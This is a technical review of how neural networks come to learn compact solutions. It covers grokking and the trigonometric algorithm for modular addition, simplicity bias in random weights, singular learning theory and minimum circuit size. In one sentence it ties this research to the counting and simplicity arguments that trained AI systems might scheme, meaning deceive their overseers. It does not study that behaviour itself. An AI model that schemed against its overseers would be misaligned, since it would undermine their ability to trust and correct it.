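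In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%, a late jump known as grokking.

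### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds:

1. It turns each number $a$ into an angle, $ka/113$ of a full turn, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the angle as a sine and a cosine.
2. It multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get those of the combined angle, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$.
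3. It compares the combined angle with the angle of each possible answer $c$. The score is the cosine of the difference, which is 1 for a perfect match.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The total score of an answer is therefore roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

As in Ganesan's five-parameter adding network, the repeating cosine takes care of the wrap-around.

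The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 100 becomes 44/113 of a turn and 50 becomes 22/113. Together they make 66/113, which is also the angle for 37. But the angle for 45 is 65/113, so 45 scores almost as well. The other frequencies separate them. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
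| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer gets more than 2.59.

To check that the network works this way, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from its output, and it did no better than guessing. When they removed everything else, the test loss fell by 70%.

A lookup table for this task has 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits in total. The algorithm needs only a short program and five frequencies of about 6 bits each. The network that contains the algorithm is much bigger, with about 226,000 weights, but it is compact when measured by rank. The matrix that turns the 512 hidden neurons into scores for the 113 answers could have rank 113, but it is very close to rank 10, with one sine and one cosine for each frequency.

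### What happens before the jump

The algorithm develops gradually, even though grokking looks sudden. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five final frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of those frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it built the algorithm while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay then removed what the network had memorised.

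### Why weight decay favours the algorithm

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the switch as a competition between two circuits, or mechanisms, in the same network, one that memorises and one that generalises. Giving the right answers higher scores keeps reducing the ordinary loss, but it requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. Training should therefore shift weight towards the more efficient circuit, even if the less efficient one developed first.

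The memorising circuit has to store every example, so unlike the general circuit, it needs more weight as the training set grows. For illustration, suppose memorising needs one unit of squared weight for every 20 examples, and the general circuit always needs 80 units. Memorising then needs less squared weight than the general circuit below 1,600 examples and more above. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it shouldn't change this critical size.

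Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on the same task:

- Networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, needed larger weights for the same scores as the training set grew. Networks that used the general algorithm did not.
- They trained networks on all the pairs until they had the general algorithm, then continued with only some of the pairs. Below a certain number of pairs, accuracy on the rest collapsed to nearly zero. The threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay.
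- They trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, as if the two circuits were evenly matched.

The second result, called ungrokking, is the most striking. The smaller training set contained nothing that contradicted the algorithm, and the network already had a perfect solution, but gradient descent still moved away from it. So weight decay favours this algorithm only when there is enough data that memorising it would take larger weights than the algorithm does. The third result is weaker evidence, since it was rare and the theory didn't strictly require it.

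Nanda and colleagues' runs with other moduli fit this account. Modulo 53, where 30% of the pairs is only about 840 examples, the network never generalised with the original weight decay, but it did when they made the weight decay five times as strong. Modulo 401, where 30% is about 48,000 examples, it generalised straight away, with no grokking. Efficiency alone doesn't explain why stronger weight decay helped modulo 53, but the stronger weight decay could have sped up a switch that would otherwise have taken too long.

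### Grokking without weight decay

The biggest problem for the efficiency account is that other researchers have seen grokking without any weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself also favours the efficient circuit. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, but dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked too. It led to grokking in all three runs at each of two settings.

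Weights don't have to shrink for generalisation to begin, either. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23, and its test loss fell sharply while its total weight norm was still growing. They think weight decay was already removing unhelpful frequencies from each neuron while the ordinary loss strengthened the useful ones. That's compatible with circuit efficiency, but it means the total norm is a poor guide to when a network will start to generalise.

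Another group of theories, which He and colleagues summarise, describes grokking as a shift from lazy training, where the hidden layers barely change, to training that learns new features. This shift could explain why the general circuit takes so long to develop, a question Varma and colleagues leave open.

### How many frequencies does it need?

In exact arithmetic, one frequency is enough, because 113 is prime and only the correct answer scores exactly 1. But the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network would need very large weights to give the correct answer a high probability. Nanda and colleagues' networks used two to five frequencies when trained with weight decay and five to nine when trained with dropout.

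McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If the frequencies are random and count equally, then $m$ of them give the correct answer a lead of more than $\delta m$ over every other answer, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

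$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. So the trained transformers use about as many frequencies as a network needs for a reasonable lead, though several times the bare minimum.

The number of frequencies a network learns depends heavily on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learns about $n/2$ frequencies, which is nearly all of them. Networks that also learn how to represent the numbers, or that have more layers, learn only a handful. They don't know why. He and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of neurons, using every frequency gives the correct answer its largest lead over the other answers, so a network that is less compact by number of frequencies can make better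 use of its neurons.

Training doesn't reliably find the most efficient set of frequencies either. Varma and colleagues saw large differences in efficiency between runs with different random starts. They suspect that the starting weights determine which version of the algorithm gradient descent finds.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in different ways. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock. In the other algorithm, the pizza, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The score at each frequency is

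$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{n}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}$$

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is a weakness because two numbers opposite each other on the circle have their midpoint at the centre whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite each other at one frequency usually aren't at another.

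The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can provide. The pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced learned attention with a plain average, networks switched from learning the clock to learning the pizza. Wider networks were also more likely to learn the pizza. The training data were the same, so knowing the task isn't enough to predict which algorithm a network will learn.

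Many networks didn't fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, represented the numbers as clean circles. The others had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. Their cutoff for a clean circle was strict, so some of the networks that missed it may still have used a mixture of frequencies.

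McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates. In the earlier modular addition example, frequency 14 leaves both 37 and 45 as plausible answers, and frequency 35 rules out 45. Their description fits transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. But it doesn't specify the number of frequencies or neurons, so it can't show that a network is as small as possible.

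### Constructed and trained solutions

In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) compared trained networks with solutions built by algebra. The networks have one hidden layer of neurons that square their inputs. Tian proved that pieces which each satisfy part of the objective can be combined into perfect solutions that use four or six hidden neurons for each frequency. For an odd modulus $d$, the smallest of these solutions uses $2d$ neurons, while a solution that memorises every pair uses $d^2$.

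Tian then trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on 90% of the pairs. About 95% of the groups of neurons that gradient descent produced, one group per frequency, matched the constructions. Using the shares of four-neuron and six-neuron groups that Tian reports, one can estimate how many neurons the trained solutions used:

| Modulus | Smallest construction | Trained, estimated | Memorising every pair |
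|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 46 | 55 | 529 |
| 71 | 142 | 158 | 5,041 |
| 127 | 254 | 273 | 16,129 |

By this measure, training came within about 20% of the smallest construction, and within about 7% for the largest modulus. However, Tian didn't prove that no smaller solution exists. The 512-neuron networks were also too small to hold the memorising solutions in the last column, so these runs don't show that training would avoid them. A separate run with 1,024 neurons and a modulus of 23 gives better evidence on this point, because it still ended up with groups of four and six.

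The algorithm needs fewer neurons than memorisation but more nonzero weights. Each neuron in a memorising solution needs only three nonzero weights, one for each input and one for the answer. For a modulus of 113, that comes to about 38,000. The smallest construction of the algorithm has only 226 neurons, but nearly all of their weights are nonzero, so it has about 77,000. This may be related to Nanda and colleagues' finding that their networks never grokked with an L1 penalty, which favours weights of exactly zero. They tried only three penalty strengths, so a weaker one might have worked.

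Tian also proved that some larger perfect solutions connect to smaller ones by a path along which the loss stays at zero, so weight decay can push training towards the smaller ones. No one has proved that such a path leads from memorising to the algorithm. Some constructions that work equally well never appeared in training, so gradient descent must be biased in ways the theory doesn't capture. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025) extends Tian's algebra and argues that training tends towards solutions with this algebraic structure under certain geometric constraints, though other perfect solutions may exist.

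### How the frequencies emerge

Any list of 113 weights can be written as a sum of waves, just as a sound is a sum of tones, so a neuron with random weights contains a little of every frequency. He et al. proved that these frequencies compete during training. Each has a size and an alignment, which measures how well the neuron's input and output waves fit together. The frequency that starts largest and best aligned grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron's weights.

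A small early advantage can be decisive because a frequency's growth speeds up with its size. Suppose, in a simplified version, that each frequency grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, and that one starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01. At time 45, the first has reached 0.2 and the second 0.018, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 11.

Each neuron gives a noisy score, but with enough neurons most of the noise cancels. For 3 + 10 modulo 23, He and colleagues' formula gives the correct answer, 13, a score of 10.5, up to a common factor. It gives 4.75 to 6 and 20, which are double the two inputs, and −1 to every other answer.

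The proof covers the early training of networks that square their inputs and start with small weights. The same paper's account of grokking rests on experiments. Levine asks, in general, which algorithm training selects among those that fit the data, and it is still an open problem whether the geometry of the loss forces training to select this one. The algorithm isn't limited to one kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

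### Why this task is easier than parity

Modular addition has an unusually simple description in terms of waves. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, point out that $a+b$ corresponds to a single wave over all pairs $(a,b)$, while $ab$ and $a^2+b^2$ need many. They built a network that can only combine a few particular waves. Over 585 runs modulo 97, whether a task used only those waves correctly predicted success or failure 99.8% of the time. The network either learned a task almost at once or couldn't fit the training data. An ordinary ReLU network memorised every task, and on the harder ones it generalised thousands of steps later. So needing many waves may make a task slower to learn, but doesn't necessarily prevent a network from learning it.

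A parity is also a single wave in this sense, so being a single wave can't be enough. One difference is that there are only 12,769 functions of the form $ma + nb$ modulo 113. Applied to these functions, the variance bound for parities allows the part of the gradient that depends on the target to be as large as about $G/113$, compared with $G/32{,}768$ for parities of 30 bits.

Parts of the algorithm are useful on their own, unlike half of a large parity circuit. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 33% of answers right, and with three circles it got 91%. A network can also start with any of 56 frequencies, whereas a parity has only one correct subset of bits.

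Training can sometimes find an algorithm whose parts are useless alone, though. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random sequences in which one stretch appears twice. To predict the second copy, one attention head has to record which symbol came before each position, and another has to use this record to find the earlier copy. Neither head reduces the loss without the other, but the network learned both. They suspect that random weights already contain faint versions of each head. A head that attends equally to all earlier symbols, for example, picks up a little information about the previous one. Any improvement in one head then means that improving the other reduces the loss more. If that's right, a network might also learn a search procedure this way, but the procedure would probably need many more than two parts to be present at once.

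## Small Boolean functions: does training choose as a random draw of weights would?

Training can find the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition but misses large parities, although both are compact. One theory is that training finds each function about as often as it would turn up among randomly drawn weights that fit the training data. A function's chance of being found would then depend on its volume, the share of all weight settings that compute it. The simplicity and counting arguments for scheming depend on training working roughly like this.

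### A hundred million random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured volumes in a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output. Each input is a bit, so there are 128 possible input combinations, and a function is a list of 128 output bits, one for each combination. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The network can probably compute nearly all of them, since it perfectly learned each of 1,000 chosen at random.

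They then drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one computed. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in $10^{22}$. Instead, some functions appeared over and over, and these were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string mostly repeats patterns that it already contains. It serves as a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The probability of a function $f$ with complexity $K(f)$ stayed below

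$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the same for every function. In this network, $a$ was about 0.38 and $b$ about 0, so a function with complexity 50 has a probability of at most one in 500,000, and one with complexity 100 at most one in 275 billion.

The bound works in only one direction. Complex functions must be rare, but a simple function can be rare too.

### What training finds

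Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the network on half of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. They compared it with a learner that picks at random from the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training half. This learner nearly always picks a complex function and does no better than guessing on new inputs. The trained network found much simpler functions and made fewer errors, unless the target was close to the maximum complexity.

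The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the target's complexity, whereas drawing random weights until they fit would take exponentially longer. So the theory can only describe which solution training reaches, not how it gets there.

Suppose three functions fit the training data, and random weights compute them with probabilities $2^{-10}$, $2^{-12}$ and $2^{-12}$. Among the draws that fit, the first function appears two thirds of the time and the others a sixth each. These shares are the Bayesian posterior, obtained by taking the random-weight probabilities as the prior and ruling out every function that contradicts the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) compared such shares with how often SGD ended at each function, for a range of architectures and datasets, and found that they correlated "remarkably well". The remaining differences depended on choices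 such as the batch size, learning rate and optimiser.

This is good evidence for the theory, with two limits. The Bayesian shares were estimates from Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks. A "function" here means only a set of answers, so two networks that get the same answers by different mechanisms count as the same function. The agreement so far doesn't show that training picks compact mechanisms as often as a random draw would.

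### Larger starting weights

If volume determines what training finds, changing the volumes should change the result. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, changed the volumes in a ten-layer network that uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Drawing the network's weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias towards simple functions.

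A small weakening of the bias toward simple functions matters because there are many more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls only as $2^{-K/2}$, each level is 32 times as likely as the level 10 units below it, and nearly all random networks are complex.

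The first case is close to what Mingard and colleagues found when the standard deviation of the weights was 1. When it was 8, complex functions dominated, even though the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. The difference persisted after training. Networks that started with small weights usually found a function simpler than the target, while those that started with large weights usually found a more complex one and generalised worse on simple targets. Mingard and colleagues also predicted the main trends in the trained networks' complexity from the complexity of random networks and an estimate of how often functions of each complexity would fit the data.

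However, larger starting weights change the path of training as well as the volumes. They can cause lazy training, which might explain some of the worse generalisation. The experiment is also hard to repeat with ReLU networks, because their bias barely changes with the size of the weights.

### The padding argument

A counting argument suggests that short solutions have large volumes. Suppose the weights take up $d$ bits in total, and a solution works as long as $k$ of them have the right values. The other $d-k$ bits can be anything, so $2^{d-k}$ of the $2^d$ possible settings implement the solution. A solution that fixes 20 bits therefore fills $2^{-20}$ of the space, no matter how many spare weights the network has.

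This is the padding argument, and the comparison of 1,000-bit files in the replies to Belrose and Pope was an example of it. For computer programs, it is half of the *coding theorem*, which is about a universal computer that reads coin flips as its program. The probability that the computer prints a particular string is $2^{-K}$, up to a constant factor, where $K$ is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The probability can't be much lower, because the computer ignores any coin flips after the end of the shortest program. The other half, that the probability can't be much higher, is harder to prove. It holds because a string with enough long programs to make it likely would also have a short one.

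The weak point is that a network's weights may be poorly suited to encoding programs. A network without loops, like a circuit, may need a separate copy of a step for each repetition, so there may be no way to set its weights that implements a short, repetitive program and leaves many of them free to vary.

*From SLT to AIT* separates what holds for any network from what depends on the architecture. If a Bayesian learner starts with a uniform distribution over the weights, and the settings that behave almost exactly like some good predictor fill $2^{-1000}$ of the space, then the learner's total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most about 1,000 bits, plus a small tolerance for each example. Over a million examples, the 1,000 bits come to 0.001 bits each. The bound holds even if the data change character along the way, as when a classifier trained on outdoor pictures is then given indoor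 ones.

But the result is only useful if a good predictor has a large volume in that architecture. The post's conjecture is that short programs have large volumes in some networks, though according to the post this is probably false for arbitrary ones. For example, polynomials also have adjustable parameters, but there is little reason to expect random polynomials to behave like random programs. The conjecture has been hard to prove even for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can imitate any computer with limited time and memory.

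### The shortest logical formula

Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), studies a two-layer network whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron checks a condition such as "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off", and the output neuron detects whether any condition holds. The network is therefore a logical formula made of ANDs joined by ORs, with an optional NOT in front of the whole thing. The formula's length is the number of bits mentioned in its conditions, counting repeats. This equals the number of nonzero first-layer weights, so formula length and weight norm are the same measure of compactness here.

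100 million random draws of the weights produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions of four bits, and functions with short formulas were generally much more common. But parities were rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length, so even in this network, the length of a function's formula doesn't determine how much of the weight space it occupies.

Parity also shows how much the length of a function's description depends on the language. The formula for the parity of $k$ bits needs $2^{k-1}$ conditions that mention $k$ bits each, so its length is 32 for four bits and 448 for seven. By the gate count of Carmosino and colleagues, a circuit for seven bits needs 18 gates. This network can't use that circuit, because it can't compute one XOR and pass the result to the next.

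The weights can take only three values, so gradient descent doesn't apply. Mingard instead used a sampler that proposes random changes to the weights and accepts them more often when they lower the loss. With weight decay, the sampler perfectly learned the parity of four of the seven input bits, and the network's first layer contained exactly the shortest formula, which has eight conditions. Without weight decay, the first layer was still fairly sparse, but the network generalised much worse.

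For parities of six or seven bits, the sampler never did better than chance, with or without weight decay. For seven bits, more data made it worse, probably because flipping any bit reverses the parity, so all the nearest neighbours of an unseen string have the opposite label. A network biased toward short formulas tends to give similar strings the same label, so training it on more of those neighbours makes it more likely to mislabel the unseen string.

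So this sampler can reach the most compact solution from a random start when weight decay favors that solution and the formula is short. A greedy search that makes the best single change to the weights at each step gave similar learning curves, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the sampler. Neither method is gradient descent. Finding the shortest formula is also NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for every function.

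### Volume when the weights are continuous

Real weights aren't fixed or free bits. Some need high precision, others need little, and some matter only when another weight has a certain value. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, handles this by measuring how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. Let $v(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of settings whose error is at most $\varepsilon$. Under mild conditions, for small $\varepsilon$,

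$$v(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant.

For an ordinary bowl with two weights, $a^2+b^2$, the good settings form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. A bowl with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$. Levine compares this with the error $a^2b^2$. A network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ has this error if the input is 1 and the right answer is 0. The error is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross instead of a point. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area where $a^2b^2 \le \varepsilon$ is

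$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

so $\lambda$ is 1/2 and $m$ is 2. The table gives the good settings as a share of the whole square.

| Largest error allowed | Bowl, $a^2+b^2$ | Cross, $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

The last row means, by the padding argument, that a good setting takes about 20 bits to specify in the bowl and 7 in the cross, although both have two weights.

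Watanabe proved that this volume controls how a Bayesian learner weighs complexity against fit. Take the probability that the model gives to $n$ examples, averaged over all weight settings according to how plausible they were beforehand. Minus its logarithm is the free energy, $F_n$, which is a description length for the data. Watanabe's formula is

$$F_n = nS_n + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

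The first term is the description length of the data under the true rule, and the last is an error that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The middle terms are the extra description length from not knowing the rule in advance. With 1,000 weights and a million examples, $\lambda \log n$ is about 6,900 for a bowl, where $\lambda$ is 500, but only 690 if $\lambda$ is 50.

The formula also applies near each perfect solution separately. If one solution has a coefficient of 10 and another has 12, then after 1,000 examples the Bayesian learner favours the first by a factor of about $1{,}000^2$, or a million, ignoring constants. This makes precise the idea that learning favours simple solutions, provided that there are enough independent examples and the model can represent the truth exactly.

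The bound in *From SLT to AIT* applies to Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. A Bayesian learner considers every setting of the weights, however hard it is to reach, while gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. Parity shows how large the difference can be. A ReLU network with 31 hidden neurons can compute the parity of 30 bits with about 1,000 weights. If each weight needs about 10 bits of precision, the settings that work fill at least $2^{-10{,}000}$ of the space. By the bound, a Bayesian learner would then lose at most about 10,000 bits in total, or 0.1 bits per example over 100,000 examples. Gradient descent would need about a billion examples just to detect the signal in its gradient.

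Researchers usually estimate the learning coefficient around a solution that training has already found, by adding noise to gradient descent and measuring how much the loss rises. The estimate measures how simple that solution is but doesn't show why training reached it.

### Does the optimiser matter?

One direct test replaces gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a set of them fits the training data. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), early experiments by Chiang and colleagues found that such methods generalise about as well as gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. In 2024, Peleg and Hein disputed this, attributing the similar performance to details of the set-up. They found that guess and check did worse, but they could use at most 32 training examples because random guesses almost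 never fit more. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics to handle more data and found that, in most cases, typical networks with low training loss generalise as well as trained ones.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the disagreement. They used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They ran a random walk through the weights rather than guessing until some fit the data, and steered the walk increasingly away from levels of accuracy it had already visited often. The amount of steering needed at each level shows how many settings of the weights have that accuracy. The longest run took nearly four weeks.

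These are the results for the smallest network. The last column is the error rate of a typical random network that fits the training data, divided by the error rate of gradient descent.

| Pictures | Training examples | Random draw, accuracy | Gradient descent, accuracy | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
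| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap in accuracy generally shrinks as the data grow, but it has to shrink as both methods improve, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. On digits, the ratio of the two methods' errors rose, though it fell from 1.6 to 1.4 when they trained with small batches. The volume of good solutions explains much of why these networks generalise, since random draws reach 75% accuracy on digits where guessing would get 10%, but gradient descent improved on random draws in every case they tested.

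In one setting, gradient descent provably finds a compact solution that a random draw of weights almost never would. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the recovery of low-rank matrices from incomplete measurements. As the hidden layers of a linear network get wider, guess and check, which draws random weights until they fit the measurements, becomes no better on the unmeasured part than a random draw that ignores the data. Each entry of the product matrix is then a sum of many random terms, and the entries become practically independent, so the known part contains no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small weights still recovers the matrix, at least with two layers and suitable measurements.

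Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1, so if the target has rank 1, guess and check becomes nearly perfect as layers are added. Alexander and colleagues prove this for weights rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size. So the volume of the same kind of solution can range from tiny to large depending on the architecture.

Gradient descent can also favour less compact solutions. A commenter on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* argues that drawing at random from all the weight settings that fit the data is a completely different learning algorithm from gradient descent, because gradient descent is local. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* describes how this locality might favour a collection of easy parts over a shorter algorithm that works only when complete, since gradient descent takes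 whatever lowers the loss soonest and then builds on it.

The post compares an algorithm made of two useful 10-parameter circuits with a single 20-parameter circuit. Suppose for illustration that each parameter has an even chance of being right. Guessing all 20 at once takes about a million attempts, while guessing two sets of 10 separately takes about 2,000. The two theories disagree most clearly when the single circuit is somewhat shorter. A single 15-parameter circuit has 32 times the volume of the two-part algorithm but takes 16 times as many guesses to find. The functions that Abbe and colleagues studied are a proven case of this kind. SGD learns the longer one sooner because its parts are useful on their own.

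The post's own experiments are weaker evidence. In one, each picture combined a digit with a pattern that had the same label, and the network learned to recognise both, although either would have been enough. But using both lowers the loss. If each method confidently classifies 90% of the pictures and they fail independently, both fail on only 1%. A random network with an equally low loss would probably use both too. In the other experiment, on modular addition, the circuits for different frequencies often formed in pairs or triples, whereas a purely greedy search should find them one at a time.

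The disagreement may partly be about different kinds of network. In the thesis, Mingard finds that optimisers approximate Bayesian sampling in wide networks, but that the approximation fails when networks learn new features. If so, the random-draw theory is least reliable where training produces new features, as it does in modular addition.

### Two open problems

In September 2026, Levine posed two problems whose solutions would help connect the learning coefficient to what training finds. One is whether the smallest coefficient forces a network to use the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition. The network has one hidden layer with at least $2p-1$ neurons, where the modulus $p$ is odd. Each neuron looks up a number for each of the two inputs, adds the two numbers and squares the sum. Some settings of the weights give perfect answers with a single frequency in each neuron. The problem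 is to determine whether, among all perfect settings within a limited distance, those with the smallest coefficient always have this form, apart from neurons that contribute nothing.

The smallest interesting case has a modulus of 5, nine neurons and 135 weights. All perfect settings of the weights give the same answers, so they differ only in how they compute them. A proof would show that the simplest solution by volume is also one that people can read from the weights, while a counterexample would show that these two kinds of simplicity can differ. Neither result would establish that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest coefficient.

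The other problem, which Levine calls "Opposing staircases", does involve the path of training. When a linear network starts with small weights, its loss falls in steps as it moves from one saddle point to the next. Levine asks whether the learning coefficient rises in steps at the same time. If it does, gradient flow would move from simpler solutions to more complex ones, in the sense of complexity that matters for Bayesian learning.

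The coefficient isn't defined at a saddle point, which is part of the difficulty. Some nearby settings have a lower loss, so the volume of settings that are at least as good doesn't shrink to zero. Levine suggests counting only the settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle point's, above or below. With one weight in each layer, however, the exponent this gives falls from 1 at the saddle point to 1/2 at the minimum, instead of rising. This is because the loss changes in proportion to $ab$ near the saddle point, where both weights are zero, and in proportion to $(ab-s)^2$ near the minimum, where $ab$ equals the target $s$. A proof that the coefficient always rises would therefore need a different definition.

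## Residual networks as approximate minimisers of circuit size

Volume and the learning coefficient measure compactness through the space of weights. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, instead counts logic gates, and argues that training a residual network, a common type of deep network, amounts to searching for a small circuit that fits the data. The theorems describe the weights that minimise a particular measure, but it is not yet known whether gradient descent reaches those weights. It would be remarkable if it did, because people have been looking for a fast way to find the smallest circuit since the 1950s.

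### Finding the smallest circuit

The minimum circuit size problem is to decide whether some circuit with at most $s$ gates computes a function, given $s$ and the function's complete table of outputs. It is easy to check a proposed circuit by running it on every row of the table, but much harder to find one. Jacot counts at most $(3T^2)^T$ circuits with $T$ gates, because each gate is an AND, an OR or a NOT and takes its inputs from at most two others. This bound is about $6 \times 10^{24}$ for 10 gates and $4 \times 10^{61}$ for 20. Joining the smallest circuits for a function's parts doesn't generally give the smallest circuit for the whole, because the parts can share gates. According to a 2023 paper by Rahul Ilango, which Jacot quotes, no known algorithm does much better than brute force.

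There is good reason to doubt that a fast algorithm for finding the minimum circuit size exists. A pseudorandom function of 40 bits might have a circuit with 10,000 gates, while a truly random one almost certainly needs around 27 billion, by Shannon's count. A fast algorithm could tell the two apart, so pseudorandom functions couldn't exist, as Murray and Williams point out in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*. According to *Quantum Meets the Minimum Circuit Size Problem* (2021), such an algorithm could also be used to invert any one-way function.

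Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm for the problem is impossible. The problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If P equals NP, every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, so proving that this one doesn't would also prove that P and NP differ. Whether they differ was still an open question in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that neither people nor machines were likely to prove that they differ in Fortnow's lifetime. Results that don't depend on unproved assumptions are much weaker. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016), for example, cites a proof that small circuits with a fixed number of layers can't solve the problem.

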